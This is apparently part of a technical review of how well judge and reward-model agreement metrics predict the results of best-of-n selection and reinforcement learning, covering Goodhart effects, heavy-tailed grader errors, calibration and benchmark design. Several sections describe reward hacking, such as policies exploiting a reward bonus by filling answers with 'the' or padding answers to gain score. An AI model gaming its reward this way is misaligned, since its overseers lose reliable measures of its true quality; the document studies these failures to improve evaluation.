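On CLEAR, Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings were almost equally good, with Spearman correlations of 0.68 and 0.69 with the human ranking. Gemma's verdicts were consistent on 46% of the pairs furthest apart but only 9% of the closest ones. Across the 12 combinations of model and collection, ranking quality had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on the distant pairs, but only 0.25 with consistency on the close pairs.

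This is good evidence that a judge can be very indecisive about close pairs and still produce a decent ranking. It is weaker evidence about agreement with people, because the experiment on real texts measured whether judges agreed with themselves. Consistency over all pairs also had a correlation of 0.56 with ranking quality, which isn't statistically significant with 12 data points but isn't negligible either.

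### When the close pairs are the ones that count

A developer deciding whether a new version of a model beats the old one needs an evaluation that can rank systems of similar quality. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) tests how well automatic evaluations do this. One of them, AlpacaEval, has an LLM judge compare a system's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed reference model, and reports how often the system wins. Kendall's tau between the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval and the human ranking from Chatbot Arena was 0.87 across all systems, but only 0.20 for pairs of systems less than two points apart on AlpacaEval.

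Ignoring ties, this means the share of pairs in the right order fell from about 93% to about 60%. Recent papers report improvements of about two points on AlpacaEval, so the evaluation gets the comparison behind a typical claim of progress wrong about four times in ten. Arena-Hard, another automatic evaluation, fell from 0.77 to 0.21 at the same margin.

Some of the fall is unavoidable, because people also find close systems hard to order and the human ranking has its own sampling error. The results for the smallest margins are also noisy, probably because they come from few pairs. But a developer who sees a two-point gain still needs to know how reliable such a gain is, whatever causes the errors.

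These results are compatible with Brocai and Becker's, because recovering a whole ranking is a different task from choosing between two closely ranked systems. Suppose a leaderboard has ten systems: five old versions and a slightly better new version of each. A judge that ranks every old version just above its replacement but orders everything else correctly gets 40 of the 45 pairs right, for a tau of 0.78. Most people would accept that as a ranking of the field, but a developer using it to decide on upgrades would be wrong all five times. Brocai and Becker also say that close pairs matter more when the leading models perform similarly.

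A judge's mistakes also may not average out when people use it to compare systems. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2025), in *JuStRank*, tested how well judges rank systems, and this literature has encouraged the view that judges can disagree with people about many answers but still rank systems similarly. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, preregistered this view as a hypothesis and tested it on 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine systems. All five judges had low agreement with the human votes, with Cohen's kappa from 0.05 to 0.30. Kendall's tau between their system rankings and the human one ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, with a median of 0.67, below the 0.8 that the hypothesis required.

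Averaging removes a grader's random mistakes but not its consistent preferences. GPT-6 Luna, the grader with a tau of 0.17, scored Anthropic's systems 0.245 higher than voters did, on a scale where a loss is 0 and a win is 1. Voters had a clear favourite in 23 pairs of systems, and Luna failed to identify it reliably in 16 of them, even with as many as 100 verdicts per pair. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each identified the favourite reliably in 22 of the 23 pairs with only 25 verdicts per pair. Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may explain part of its poor result. Each comparison also had only one human vote, so low kappas are partly due to noise in the votes.

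### What each use needs

| Use | What the grader has to get right | A suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Picking one of several answers to a prompt | Order within the prompt, especially at the top | Recovery and the tie rate, on similar answers |
| Comparing systems | Order of the systems' average scores | Kendall's tau among systems as close as those under comparison |
| Keeping the best answers from a pool of many prompts | Order within prompts and between them | Average reference quality of the answers it keeps |
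| Estimating a pass rate | Absolute level | The grader's pass rate against the reference's |

Agreement about prompts is valuable for the third use. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) studied reward models that select the top 30% of a pool of answers, as a developer might do to build a training set. They trained two versions of a small reward model on human ratings. One learned each prompt's average rating and the differences in ratings between answers to the same prompt, and the other learned only the differences. The second version was slightly better at ordering answers to the same prompt (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%), but people had rated the answers it selected 0.12 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4.

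They also took six existing reward models and subtracted from each score the model's average score for the other answers to the same prompt. A test that only compares answers to the same prompt can't detect this change, but it lowered the average rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

Absolute score levels are even harder to transfer from one set of answers to another. For each of the six models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a score cutoff that kept 30% of the answers in one half of the HelpSteer dataset. The same cutoffs kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but five of the six kept 46% to 60% of the answers in HelpSteer2, a later dataset. Some of that increase could reflect better answers, and a developer would need new reference labels to tell how much.

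## Why does optimisation find a grader's rare large errors?

An output can get a high score because it is good, because the grader overrates it, or both. Take outputs whose true quality is 0 or 2 with equal chance, and a grader whose error is −1 or +1 with equal chance. The four combinations are equally likely:

| True quality V | Error X | Score U |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 |
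| 2 | +1 | 3 |

The errors average zero, so the grader looks unbiased on a random sample. But every output with the top score of 3 has an error of +1. Someone who keeps only those outputs gets good ones, though each is a point worse than its score.

The general rule follows from U = V + X:

cov(U, X) = var(X) + cov(V, X)

If the errors are unrelated to true quality, the last term is zero, so higher scores go with higher errors. The only exception is a grader that underrates good outputs and overrates bad ones by enough to cancel var(X).

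In best-of-n, raising an output's error raises its score and so its chance of beating the other n − 1 outputs. If errors are independent of true quality, winners therefore tend to have above-average errors. The same argument applied to V shows that winners are on average at least as good as a random pick, so independent errors can remove the benefit of selection but can't make it harmful on average. Best-of-n can do worse than a random pick on average only if errors depend on quality, as in the earlier example of a grader that overrated only bad answers.

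### How much of a gain in score is real

When V and X are independent and normally distributed, the split is simple:

average V at score u = mean V + (u − mean U) × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

The fraction at the end is the share of any gain in score that comes from true quality. It is 1/2 if quality and error have the same standard deviation. If the error's standard deviation is twice that of quality, the fraction is 1/5, so a 10-point gain in score consists of 2 points of quality and 8 points of error.

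Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and call the effect "regressional Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Under the formula, true quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls as the score rises.

The correlation between score and quality falls among the selected outputs. For the noisy grader in the earlier example, it is 0.89 overall but 0.53 among the top 1% of scores, because those scores are so close together that errors account for more of the differences. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that in the normal case this correlation approaches zero, though extremely slowly, as selection gets stricter. A weak correlation at the top doesn't show that selection has stopped working,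 since the noisy grader's picks keep improving with every increase in n.

### The curve that turns down

Gao and colleagues also measured something that the formula rules out. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences. They then optimised against the small models and tracked both scores. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the large model's score:

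best-of-n: d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the small model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. A KL penalty only acted like stopping training early, although this may depend on their settings. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

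The same kind of curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a policy directly on preference data, and measures quality by GPT-4's verdicts. The reinforcement learning formula fits those results with half the RMSE of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

Gui and colleagues have since proved that average true quality can fall as n grows under best-of-n only if it also falls somewhere as you move up the score ranking. They had the Tulu reward model score 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and found one clear fall, which occurred when the model was given the answers without the questions. The share of correct picks peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256 (95% interval 3 to 9). Answers in the top 1% of scores were correct less often than the average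 answer. The fall almost disappeared when the researchers masked the question but kept the usual chat format, so the missing question can't be the whole explanation.

### Light and heavy tails

How well an extreme score indicates quality depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that

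e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ for every t > 0

Normally distributed errors have light tails, while errors that follow a power law have heavy tails. Under a power law, doubling the size of an error always divides its frequency by the same number.

Suppose half of all answers are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = 0). To score s, a good answer needs an error of s − 1 and a bad one needs an error of s. The table shows what share of the answers with a given score are good:

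| Distribution of errors | Score 5 | Score 20 | Score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 98.9% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 (exponential tail) | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Power law, density proportional to 1/x⁴ | 70.9% | 55.1% | 51.0% |

If a grader's errors are normally distributed, an error of 5 is so much rarer than an error of 4 that an answer scoring 5 is almost certainly good. Under the power law, errors of 99 and 100 are almost equally common, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of quality.

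Gui and colleagues prove that these three outcomes hold generally when true quality has an upper limit and is independent of the grader's errors. As n grows, best-of-n approaches the best possible quality with normal errors, levels off with exponential tails, and returns to average quality with heavy tails. The return can be slow. In their simulations, quality was still rising at n = 512 with one heavy-tailed grader, although by the theorem it must eventually fall. A test with a few hundred candidates therefore can't rule out a heavy tail.

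El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit for heavy-tailed errors. At a correlation of ρ, the share of outputs selected should be at least √(1/ρ² − 1). For a correlation of 0.9, that is about half the outputs, and selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The limit is far too strict for normally distributed errors, but you can't tell from a correlation coefficient which kind of error a grader makes.

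### Unlimited score at almost no KL cost

A KL penalty is meant to stop a policy from moving to outputs that the grader misjudges. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail completely when the grader's errors have heavy tails.

The proof makes very high scores slightly more common. Suppose the starting model's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³. A new policy scores above t with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. This raises its average score by about 10 points or more, because it gains at least t points with probability 10/t. The KL cost is at most

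(10/t) × ln(10t²)

The cost is 0.16 for t = 1,000 and 0.0003 for t = 1,000,000. Replacing 10 with a larger number gives a larger gain, and a high enough t still makes the cost as small as you like. The trick doesn't work with an exponential tail, because the chance of scoring above t is then e^(−t) and the cost stays near 10 however large t becomes.

Kwa and colleagues show that if true quality, V, has a light tail, its average must approach the starting model's average as the KL divergence approaches zero. The policy can therefore earn an arbitrarily high score while its true quality barely changes.

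The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues produced something similar by adding an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to a reward model. They adjusted the KL penalty during training to target a fixed divergence. The score passed a billion, and the policy filled its answers with "the". Capping the reward would have prevented this.

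With light-tailed, independent errors, the result is the opposite. The best policy under a KL penalty with price λ multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(U/λ), up to a constant, and

e^(U/λ) = e^(V/λ) × e^(X/λ)

If X is independent of V, the second factor doesn't affect how V is distributed. True quality is then as high as it would be with a perfect grader at the same λ, and if V has no upper limit, true quality grows without limit as λ falls. The errors still make optimisation less efficient, because some of the policy's KL divergence comes from raising X. When X and V are normally distributed, a KL divergence of K raises true quality by ρ × √(2K) standard deviations, so the correlation ρ does determine the result in this case.

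Best-of-n is less exposed to rare large errors than training is, because it can make an output at most n times as likely. With n = 100, a one-in-a-million output has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being picked. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, the score under best-of-n grows only as a power of ln n, which avoids the most severe failure.

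True quality can still fall as the number of candidates grows. Kwa and colleagues simulated graders with independent errors and up to 65,536 candidates. In five of six combinations with moderately heavy-tailed errors, true quality peaked at around 100 to 1,000 candidates and then declined. With normal errors, it kept rising. In all of these cases, true quality had twice the standard deviation of the errors, so every grader's scores had the same correlation of 0.89 with true quality.

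### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They gave both models random sequences of tokens, and also gave the larger one 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores were roughly normally distributed, as were the larger model's scores for Llama's texts. The larger model's scores for random tokens could have come from either a light-tailed or a heavy-tailed distribution.

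Sampling can miss very rare outputs, so they also searched for sequences that the larger model would score highly. The best one they found was extremely unlikely to come from Llama. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.4 from Llama, about the same as best-of-n with 1.7 million candidates, and would gain only about 0.02 points. This is reasonable evidence that the two models' scores have light tails, although a better search might find something worse. Light-tailed scores usually, though not always, mean light-tailed errors.

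These results are hard to reconcile with the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured, because light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't cause one. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent of quality. Features that earn an answer undeserved points may also make it worse.

### Errors that depend on quality

A grader's errors can depend on true quality even when they average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The grader makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 on answers whose quality is between −1 and 1, and scores all others exactly. An answer of quality 10 is ten standard deviations above average, whereas an answer of quality 1 can get the same score with an error of 9, which is only 4.5 standard deviations. Practically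 all very high scores therefore go to mediocre answers. As the score rises, the average quality of the answers that get it approaches 1, because the best of the mediocre answers need the smallest errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but quality stops improving in either case.

If errors vary most on bad answers, strong selection for high scores makes the chosen answers worse. Imagine equal numbers of good answers (V = 1), with errors of standard deviation 1, and bad answers (V = −1), with errors of standard deviation 2. At a score of 2, good answers outnumber bad ones by almost 4 to 1. At a score of 4, there are twice as many bad answers as good ones, and at 6 there are almost 300 times as many. Gui and colleagues prove that with normal errors, best-of-n eventually selects answers from the quality level with the most variable errors.

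Measuring RMSE separately for good and bad answers would reveal that problem, but it can miss differences in how heavy the tails of the errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a grader whose errors have a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of quality, but have the heaviest tail for the worst outputs. As selection gets stricter, the average quality of the selected outputs falls without limit.

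### Scores between 0 and 1

Rubric scores usually have a maximum, and a bounded score can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues point out that technically no model that reads texts of limited length can produce heavy-tailed scores, since there are only finitely many such texts. A policy can still exploit a grader whose scores are bounded.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. A model writes the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time, and their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The score is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature. If only the third output has that feature, and has it fully, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The correlation between score and quality is a respectable 0.82, but the worst output has the highest score. The formula for the best policy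 under a KL penalty then gives:

| KL price λ | Share of the third output | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.10 | 9% | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 53% | 0.63 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.47 |

Light training helps because it mostly moves the policy from the second output to the first. With a lower KL penalty, the policy produces mostly the third output.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much a grader's errors matter at each score. It assumes that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that training reaches the best policy for its KL penalty. Outputs with score u then have a weight proportional to e^(u/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0.1, the top tenth of scores has 63% of the weight and the bottom half has less than 1%. Quality collapses if the grader reverses the order of the best outputs, but a grader that correctly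 orders only the top tenth soon comes close to the ideal result.

### A small average error and a large loss

Suppose a grader overrates 1% of outputs by one point and scores the rest exactly. Its RMSE is √0.01 = 0.1. If a policy writes only the overrated outputs, the grader's average error on them is 1, ten times the original RMSE.

Huang and colleagues use a coverage coefficient C to measure such shifts:

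C = average over the new policy's outputs of (new probability / starting probability)

C is 1 if nothing changes and 100 if the policy moves entirely to 1% of its former outputs, keeping their relative frequencies. The average size of the grader's errors under the new policy can be at most

√C × RMSE under the starting policy

For best-of-n, C is at most n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. With 100 candidates, the average error on the chosen outputs could therefore be about seven times the measured RMSE.

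Huang and colleagues also prove that no clever way of using the scores removes the problem entirely. Their theorem fixes a prompt and a starting policy, takes scores and true quality to lie between 0 and the same maximum, and measures RMSE on the starting policy's outputs. For any method of choosing outputs and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a combination of true quality, a grader with the given RMSE and an alternative policy with coverage of at most C for which

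regret ≥ ¼ × √C × RMSE

In the worst case, an RMSE of 0.1 with C = 100 leads to a loss of at least 0.25. A particular grader may do much better, and errors on outputs the policy never learns to write can be harmless.

Pairwise accuracy has a similar weakness. Sriraman and Block show that if a grader misorders a share ε of ordinary pairs, the win rate it reports for best-of-n against the starting model can be wrong by up to n × ε. A grader with 99% pairwise accuracy could overstate the win rate of best-of-10 by up to 10 percentage points.

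A grader's scores can correlate positively with true quality under the starting policy, yet optimising them can still give a worse result than that policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines this as reward hacking and reports it in simulations of traffic control, pandemic response and blood glucose control, and in training a language model on human preferences. In the traffic simulation, average speed was a good proxy for short commutes until it was optimised.

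Laidlaw and colleagues recommend replacing the KL penalty with one based on chi-squared divergence, which equals C − 1. The heavy-tailed example above shows why this could help. At t = 1,000,000, the policy has a KL divergence of only 0.0003, but its C is about 100 million. This is because KL uses the logarithm of how much likelier an output has become, while chi-squared uses the full ratio. In their experiments, the chi-squared penalty often gave higher true quality and was less sensitive to the weight given to the penalty.

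### What calibration guarantees

Calibration can stop selection from favouring overrated outputs. Suppose that on a given prompt, outputs with score u have an average true quality of u, for every u. If best-of-n draws its candidates independently from the same policy, the average true quality of its picks equals their average score. The proof is short:

1. The choice depends only on the n scores, with ties broken at random.
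2. Because the outputs are independent, the other scores add no information about an output's quality once you know its own score.
3. By calibration, the expected true quality of the chosen output is therefore its score.
4. Averaging over all possible sets of scores gives the result.

This holds for every n, and for any other rule that chooses by score alone. Calibration doesn't make the grader better at telling outputs apart. Multiplying the noisy grader's scores by 0.8, for instance, would calibrate it without changing any picks.

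The condition has to hold for each prompt separately. Suppose a grader's top score is 0.9, and it gives that score to some answers on each of two prompts. On the first prompt, 9% of answers get 0.9 and all of them are perfect (V = 1). On the second, 1% get 0.9 and all of them are worthless (V = 0). Over both prompts together, answers scoring 0.9 are worth 0.9 on average, so the grader looks perfectly calibrated at that score. But best-of-500 almost always finds such an answer on both prompts, so its picks are worth only about 0.5 on average.

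ECE can miss failures at the top even within one prompt. In the earlier example, overrating the top 1% of outputs by 0.5 added only 0.005 to ECE. But if the grader is calibrated elsewhere, its picks fall short of their scores by

0.5 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

on average, which is 0.32 at n = 100 and almost 0.5 at n = 500. The shortfall can be up to n times the ECE, so guaranteeing a shortfall below 0.05 at n = 100 would take an ECE below 0.0005. Checking the top scores directly is more practical, but it requires many labels. A random sample of 500 outputs contains only about five from the top 1%.

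Training can break the guarantee even if the grader was perfectly calibrated at the start. Calibration would hold if training changed each output's probability according to its score alone, as the formula with e^(U/λ) does, because the mix of outputs at each score would stay the same. But real training changes a model's general behaviour, which can alter that mix. Suppose that among answers scoring 0.8, nine in ten are sound and have a true quality of 0.85, while one in ten is padded and has a true quality of 0.35. Their average quality is 0.8, which matches the score. If the policy learns to pad its answers until nine in ten of those scoring 0.8 are padded, their average quality falls to 0.4.

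## Which metrics have predicted how an optimised model turns out?

The worst cases above show how badly an agreement metric can mislead, but not how often. To find that out, researchers have to measure several graders, optimise a model against each one and compare the resulting models. Each training run adds only one data point, so the evidence is thin. None of the training experiments described here used more than 17 graders.

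### Ten reward models that take turns as the truth

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran the fullest comparison of metrics in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on the same set of about 105,000 preference pairs, after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a different share of the pairs for each model. Each model then served as the gold standard, whose scores counted as true quality, with the other nine as imperfect graders, which gave 90 combinations of grader and gold standard.

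Wen and colleagues optimised Llama 3 8B against every reward model in two ways. One was best-of-1,280. The other was PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. They used no KL penalty, and measured the outcome with the normalised drop ratio:

NDR = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀))

J is the average score from the gold standard, π₀ is the starting model, π is the model optimised against the grader, and π* is the model optimised against the gold standard with the same settings. If the starting model averages 2, π* averages 6 and π averages 5, the ratio is 3/4. A higher ratio is better, despite the name. For best-of-n, the ratio is the same as Landesberg's recovery.

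They then calculated each grader's pairwise accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy was therefore a useful but far from reliable predictor, and graders with similar accuracy often led to quite different outcomes.

Another way to judge accuracy as a predictor is to pick the most accurate of the nine graders and see where the model optimised with it ranks. The mean reciprocal rank is 1 if that model always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. It was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, while picking a grader at random would give 0.31.

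The PPO figures are less precise than they look. Wen and colleagues reported a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with no KL penalty in their main experiment, but 0.48 for the same reward models and setting when they studied the penalty's effect. In the penalty experiment, the correlation was 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05 and 0.63 with a penalty of 0.10, but the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.52 with no penalty to 0.38 with a penalty of 0.10. A penalty therefore seemed to make accuracy better at ordering the graders overall but worse at identifying the best one.

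### Why most of the metrics did equally well

Wen and colleagues also compared metrics directly, using five answers to each prompt. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each metric's value and the outcome.

| Metric | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Spearman | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Recovery in best-of-5 | 0.666 | 0.670 |
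| Chatterjee's ξ, a newer rank correlation | 0.677 | 0.688 |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0.173 | 0.063 |
| Pairwise accuracy with only two answers per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |

Apart from ECE, the metrics that use all five answers predict almost equally well. Without ties, Kendall's tau and pairwise accuracy should give identical results, but they differ by 0.009 for best-of-n and 0.015 for PPO, perhaps because of a few ties or different samples of answers. Pearson and Spearman differ by no more than that, so the table gives no reason to prefer any one of these four metrics.

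The design of the experiment made a close result likely. All these metrics compare answers to the same prompt, so a grader can't score higher on any of them by recognising easy prompts. More importantly, the ten reward models differ mainly in how many wrong labels they learned from. A model trained on more wrong labels tends to be worse at everything, so any sensible measure of how well it orders answers will give it a lower score. The noisy grader and the rarely wrong grader in the earlier example changed places because they made different kinds of error, and there were few such differences between the reward models in this experiment.

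ECE did much worse, partly because it depends on the scale of the scores. Wen and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by score gap, then compared the share of pairs that the grader ordered correctly with the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula assigns to that gap. Halving every score would change ECE, but best-of-n would still pick the same answers. As noted earlier, a poor grader can also be perfectly calibrated.

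This is good evidence against choosing a reward model by its ECE on ordinary pairs. It doesn't test the calibration guarantee described earlier, because that guarantee depends on the scores' actual values, while ECE on pairs uses only the differences between scores.

### The test answers mattered more than the metric

On RewardBench's original pairs of answers, plain pairwise accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with the best-of-n outcome, higher than any metric in the table. When Wen and colleagues replaced those answers with answers from a single model, the correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.70 for best-of-n and from 0.53 to 0.65 for PPO, depending on which model supplied them. Changing the source of the answers therefore made a bigger difference than replacing accuracy with a correlation coefficient. Using answers from the model being optimised didn't consistently help, since it gave the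 highest correlation of any source for PPO (0.65) but the lowest for best-of-n (0.64).

How well accuracy predicted the outcome also depended on the quality of the answers being compared. Wen and colleagues ranked the answers to each prompt by true quality and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the better answer in each pair came from the middle of the ranking and the worse one from lower down. For PPO, it predicted best when the better answer came from near the top and the worse one from the middle.

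Their explanation is that PPO optimises more aggressively, so the policy comes to write high-quality answers that the grader must be able to tell apart. This is plausible for PPO but doesn't explain the best-of-n result well, because best-of-1,280 picks almost entirely from the top 1% of the grader's scores. Perhaps the best answers were so close in quality that comparisons between them were too noisy to separate the graders.

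For best-of-n, grader accuracy also predicted the outcome better when both were measured on the same kind of prompt. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on mathematics prompts, while accuracy on other categories reached at most 0.34. With PPO, the correlation between mathematics accuracy and the mathematics outcome was only 0.15, lower than the correlation between safety accuracy and the mathematics outcome (0.31). Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt affect one another during PPO because they all train the same policy.

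With a fixed number of answers to score, collecting more answers per prompt usually worked better than adding prompts. The advantage was smaller with a fixed number of human comparisons instead, and for PPO it mostly disappeared.

### Similar accuracy, different overoptimisation

If a grader's errors were normal and independent of true quality, pairwise accuracy would determine how much of any gain in score was real. Wen and colleagues calculate this relationship numerically, but the formulas for normal scores given earlier also produce an exact version. With a pairwise accuracy of a,

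share of the gain that is real = sin²(π × (a − 0.5))

An accuracy of 75% means that half of the gain is real, and an accuracy of 90% means that about 90% of it is.

Several of the actual best-of-n results did not fit this curve. True quality hardly fell as n grew when the gold standard was the reward model trained on unaltered labels, but it fell noticeably under nearly every grader when the gold standard was the reward model trained with 15% of labels swapped. Some graders in these two cases had similar accuracy, so accuracy alone could not have predicted which ones would overoptimise.

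Wen and colleagues also trained ten reward models on increasing amounts of data. Accuracy correlated much less strongly with the best-of-n outcome for these models than for a group of reward models of different sizes, possibly because the ten were too similar in accuracy.

### Benchmarks that track overoptimisation

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied 14 openly available reward models that differ in much more than label noise. They worked mostly on mathematics, where a correct final answer provides a clear measure of true quality. For each reward model, they generated 1,024 answers to each of 500 problems and fitted the best-of-n curve from Gao and colleagues, with x as the square root of the KL divergence. They then calculated

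γ = ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫ f(x) dx

where f is the curve for a perfect grader and g is the true quality of the answers that the reward model picks. They call γ the degree of overoptimisation, though in the terms used here it measures regret. A grader that picked at random would have a γ of about 1 even though true quality never fell.

A low γ was associated with good results for both best-of-64 and PPO, with an r² above 0.7 for PPO (r² is the share of variation that a straight line accounts for). The PPO result is more informative because γ is itself calculated from best-of-n, so some correlation with best-of-64 on the same problems is expected.

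Measuring γ takes over 500,000 scored answers per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a cheaper test that would track it. They tried 16 designs, and this table shows seven of them for one of the two policies:

| Correct answers | Wrong answers | What counts as success | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human solution | One from GPT-4 before preference training | Right order | 0.03 |
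| GPT-4o's rewrite of that solution | One from GPT-4 before preference training | Right order | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o's rewrite | One from a randomly chosen model | Right order | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o's rewrite | Three style variants from GPT-4o | Correct answer beats all three | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o's rewrite | Nine from randomly chosen models | Correct answer beats all nine | 0.94 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | Every correct answer beats every wrong one | 0.94 |
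| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | Share of the nine pairs in the right order | 0.89 |

The design in the first row is the mathematics part of RewardBench, and its results barely predict γ. Its human-written solutions average 219 tokens because people skip steps, while GPT-4o's rewrites average 407. A grader can therefore do well by preferring short answers, without checking the mathematics. The most useful tests pair correct and wrong answers that look alike, include several of each, and draw them from many models. Style variants of one answer add much less because they are very similar.

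This result seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that accuracy on RewardBench was a fair predictor. But they relabelled the pairs with a gold-standard reward model, and all their graders came from the same base model and training data. Kim and colleagues compared graders with different training, some of which probably had their own length biases. Pairs that are adequate for measuring label noise in otherwise identical graders can therefore be useless for choosing among real graders.

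### Why the best predictor of γ was not the best predictor of PPO

The last two rows of the table use the same answers but count success differently. Requiring every correct answer to beat every wrong one tracks γ slightly better than counting pairs does, but the order reversed for PPO. One design had an r² of about 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with PPO results, while the designs that predicted PPO best exceeded 0.83.

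The likely reason is that γ describes best-of-n, where a single overrated wrong answer can rank first and be selected. The strict test penalises this heavily. PPO learns from the scores of all the answers it samples, so a grader that misplaces one wrong answer but orders the rest correctly can still provide a useful signal. Counting pairs gives the grader credit for the answers it orders correctly. Kim and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, and recommend using γ to check a benchmark rather than designing the benchmark to match it as closely as possible.

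The argument is sensible, but the numerical evidence for it is weak. Kim and colleagues ran PPO with only nine or ten reward models per policy, so few that an r² of 0.74 is hard to distinguish from one of 0.83.

They also tested the three-against-three design outside mathematics, comparing its scores with best-of-16 results for nine reward models. Its scores predicted the results on programming tasks better than two existing benchmarks did. On safety prompts, its r² wasn't statistically significant, though its Spearman correlation was above 0.6. RM-Bench, one of the two existing benchmarks, had a strong negative correlation with the safety results.

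### A good score for best-of-n and a poor one for PPO

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), who built RewardBench 2, tested it on both kinds of optimisation. For best-of-n, 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT on seven benchmarks of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and other skills. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with their average results on those seven benchmarks. Malik and colleagues chose a fairly weak model to write the answers because stronger ones got so many of their 16 answers right that the choice of reward model mattered less. The correlation might therefore be lower for a stronger model.

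They also trained the same model by PPO with 17 of their reward models. They plotted the results without giving a correlation, but their published scores give one of 0.72. It is positive only because of three very poor reward models, which they deliberately trained on swapped labels. Without those three, the correlation is −0.72.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's score after PPO |
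|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately poor | 3 | 6 to 41 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Same model family and training prompts as the policy | 9 | 50 to 69 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Different starting model or training prompts | 5 | 66 to 73 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

The nine reward models in the middle row differed by as much as 19 points on the benchmark but led to almost the same outcome. The reward model with the highest benchmark score also gave the best result in best-of-16, but PPO with that model raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 17 points lower on the benchmark.

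Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between reward model and policy. Three of the five reward models in the last row started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy was a Tulu model. The other two started from Tulu but learned from preference data with different prompts. The gap remained when the researchers repeated the training with a lower KL penalty. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy instead of using that reward model directly.

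Switching to another accuracy benchmark wouldn't have helped. On the same 17 reward models, scores from four alternatives correlated with the RewardBench 2 scores at 0.89 to 0.97, and these benchmarks also ranked the mismatched reward models highly.

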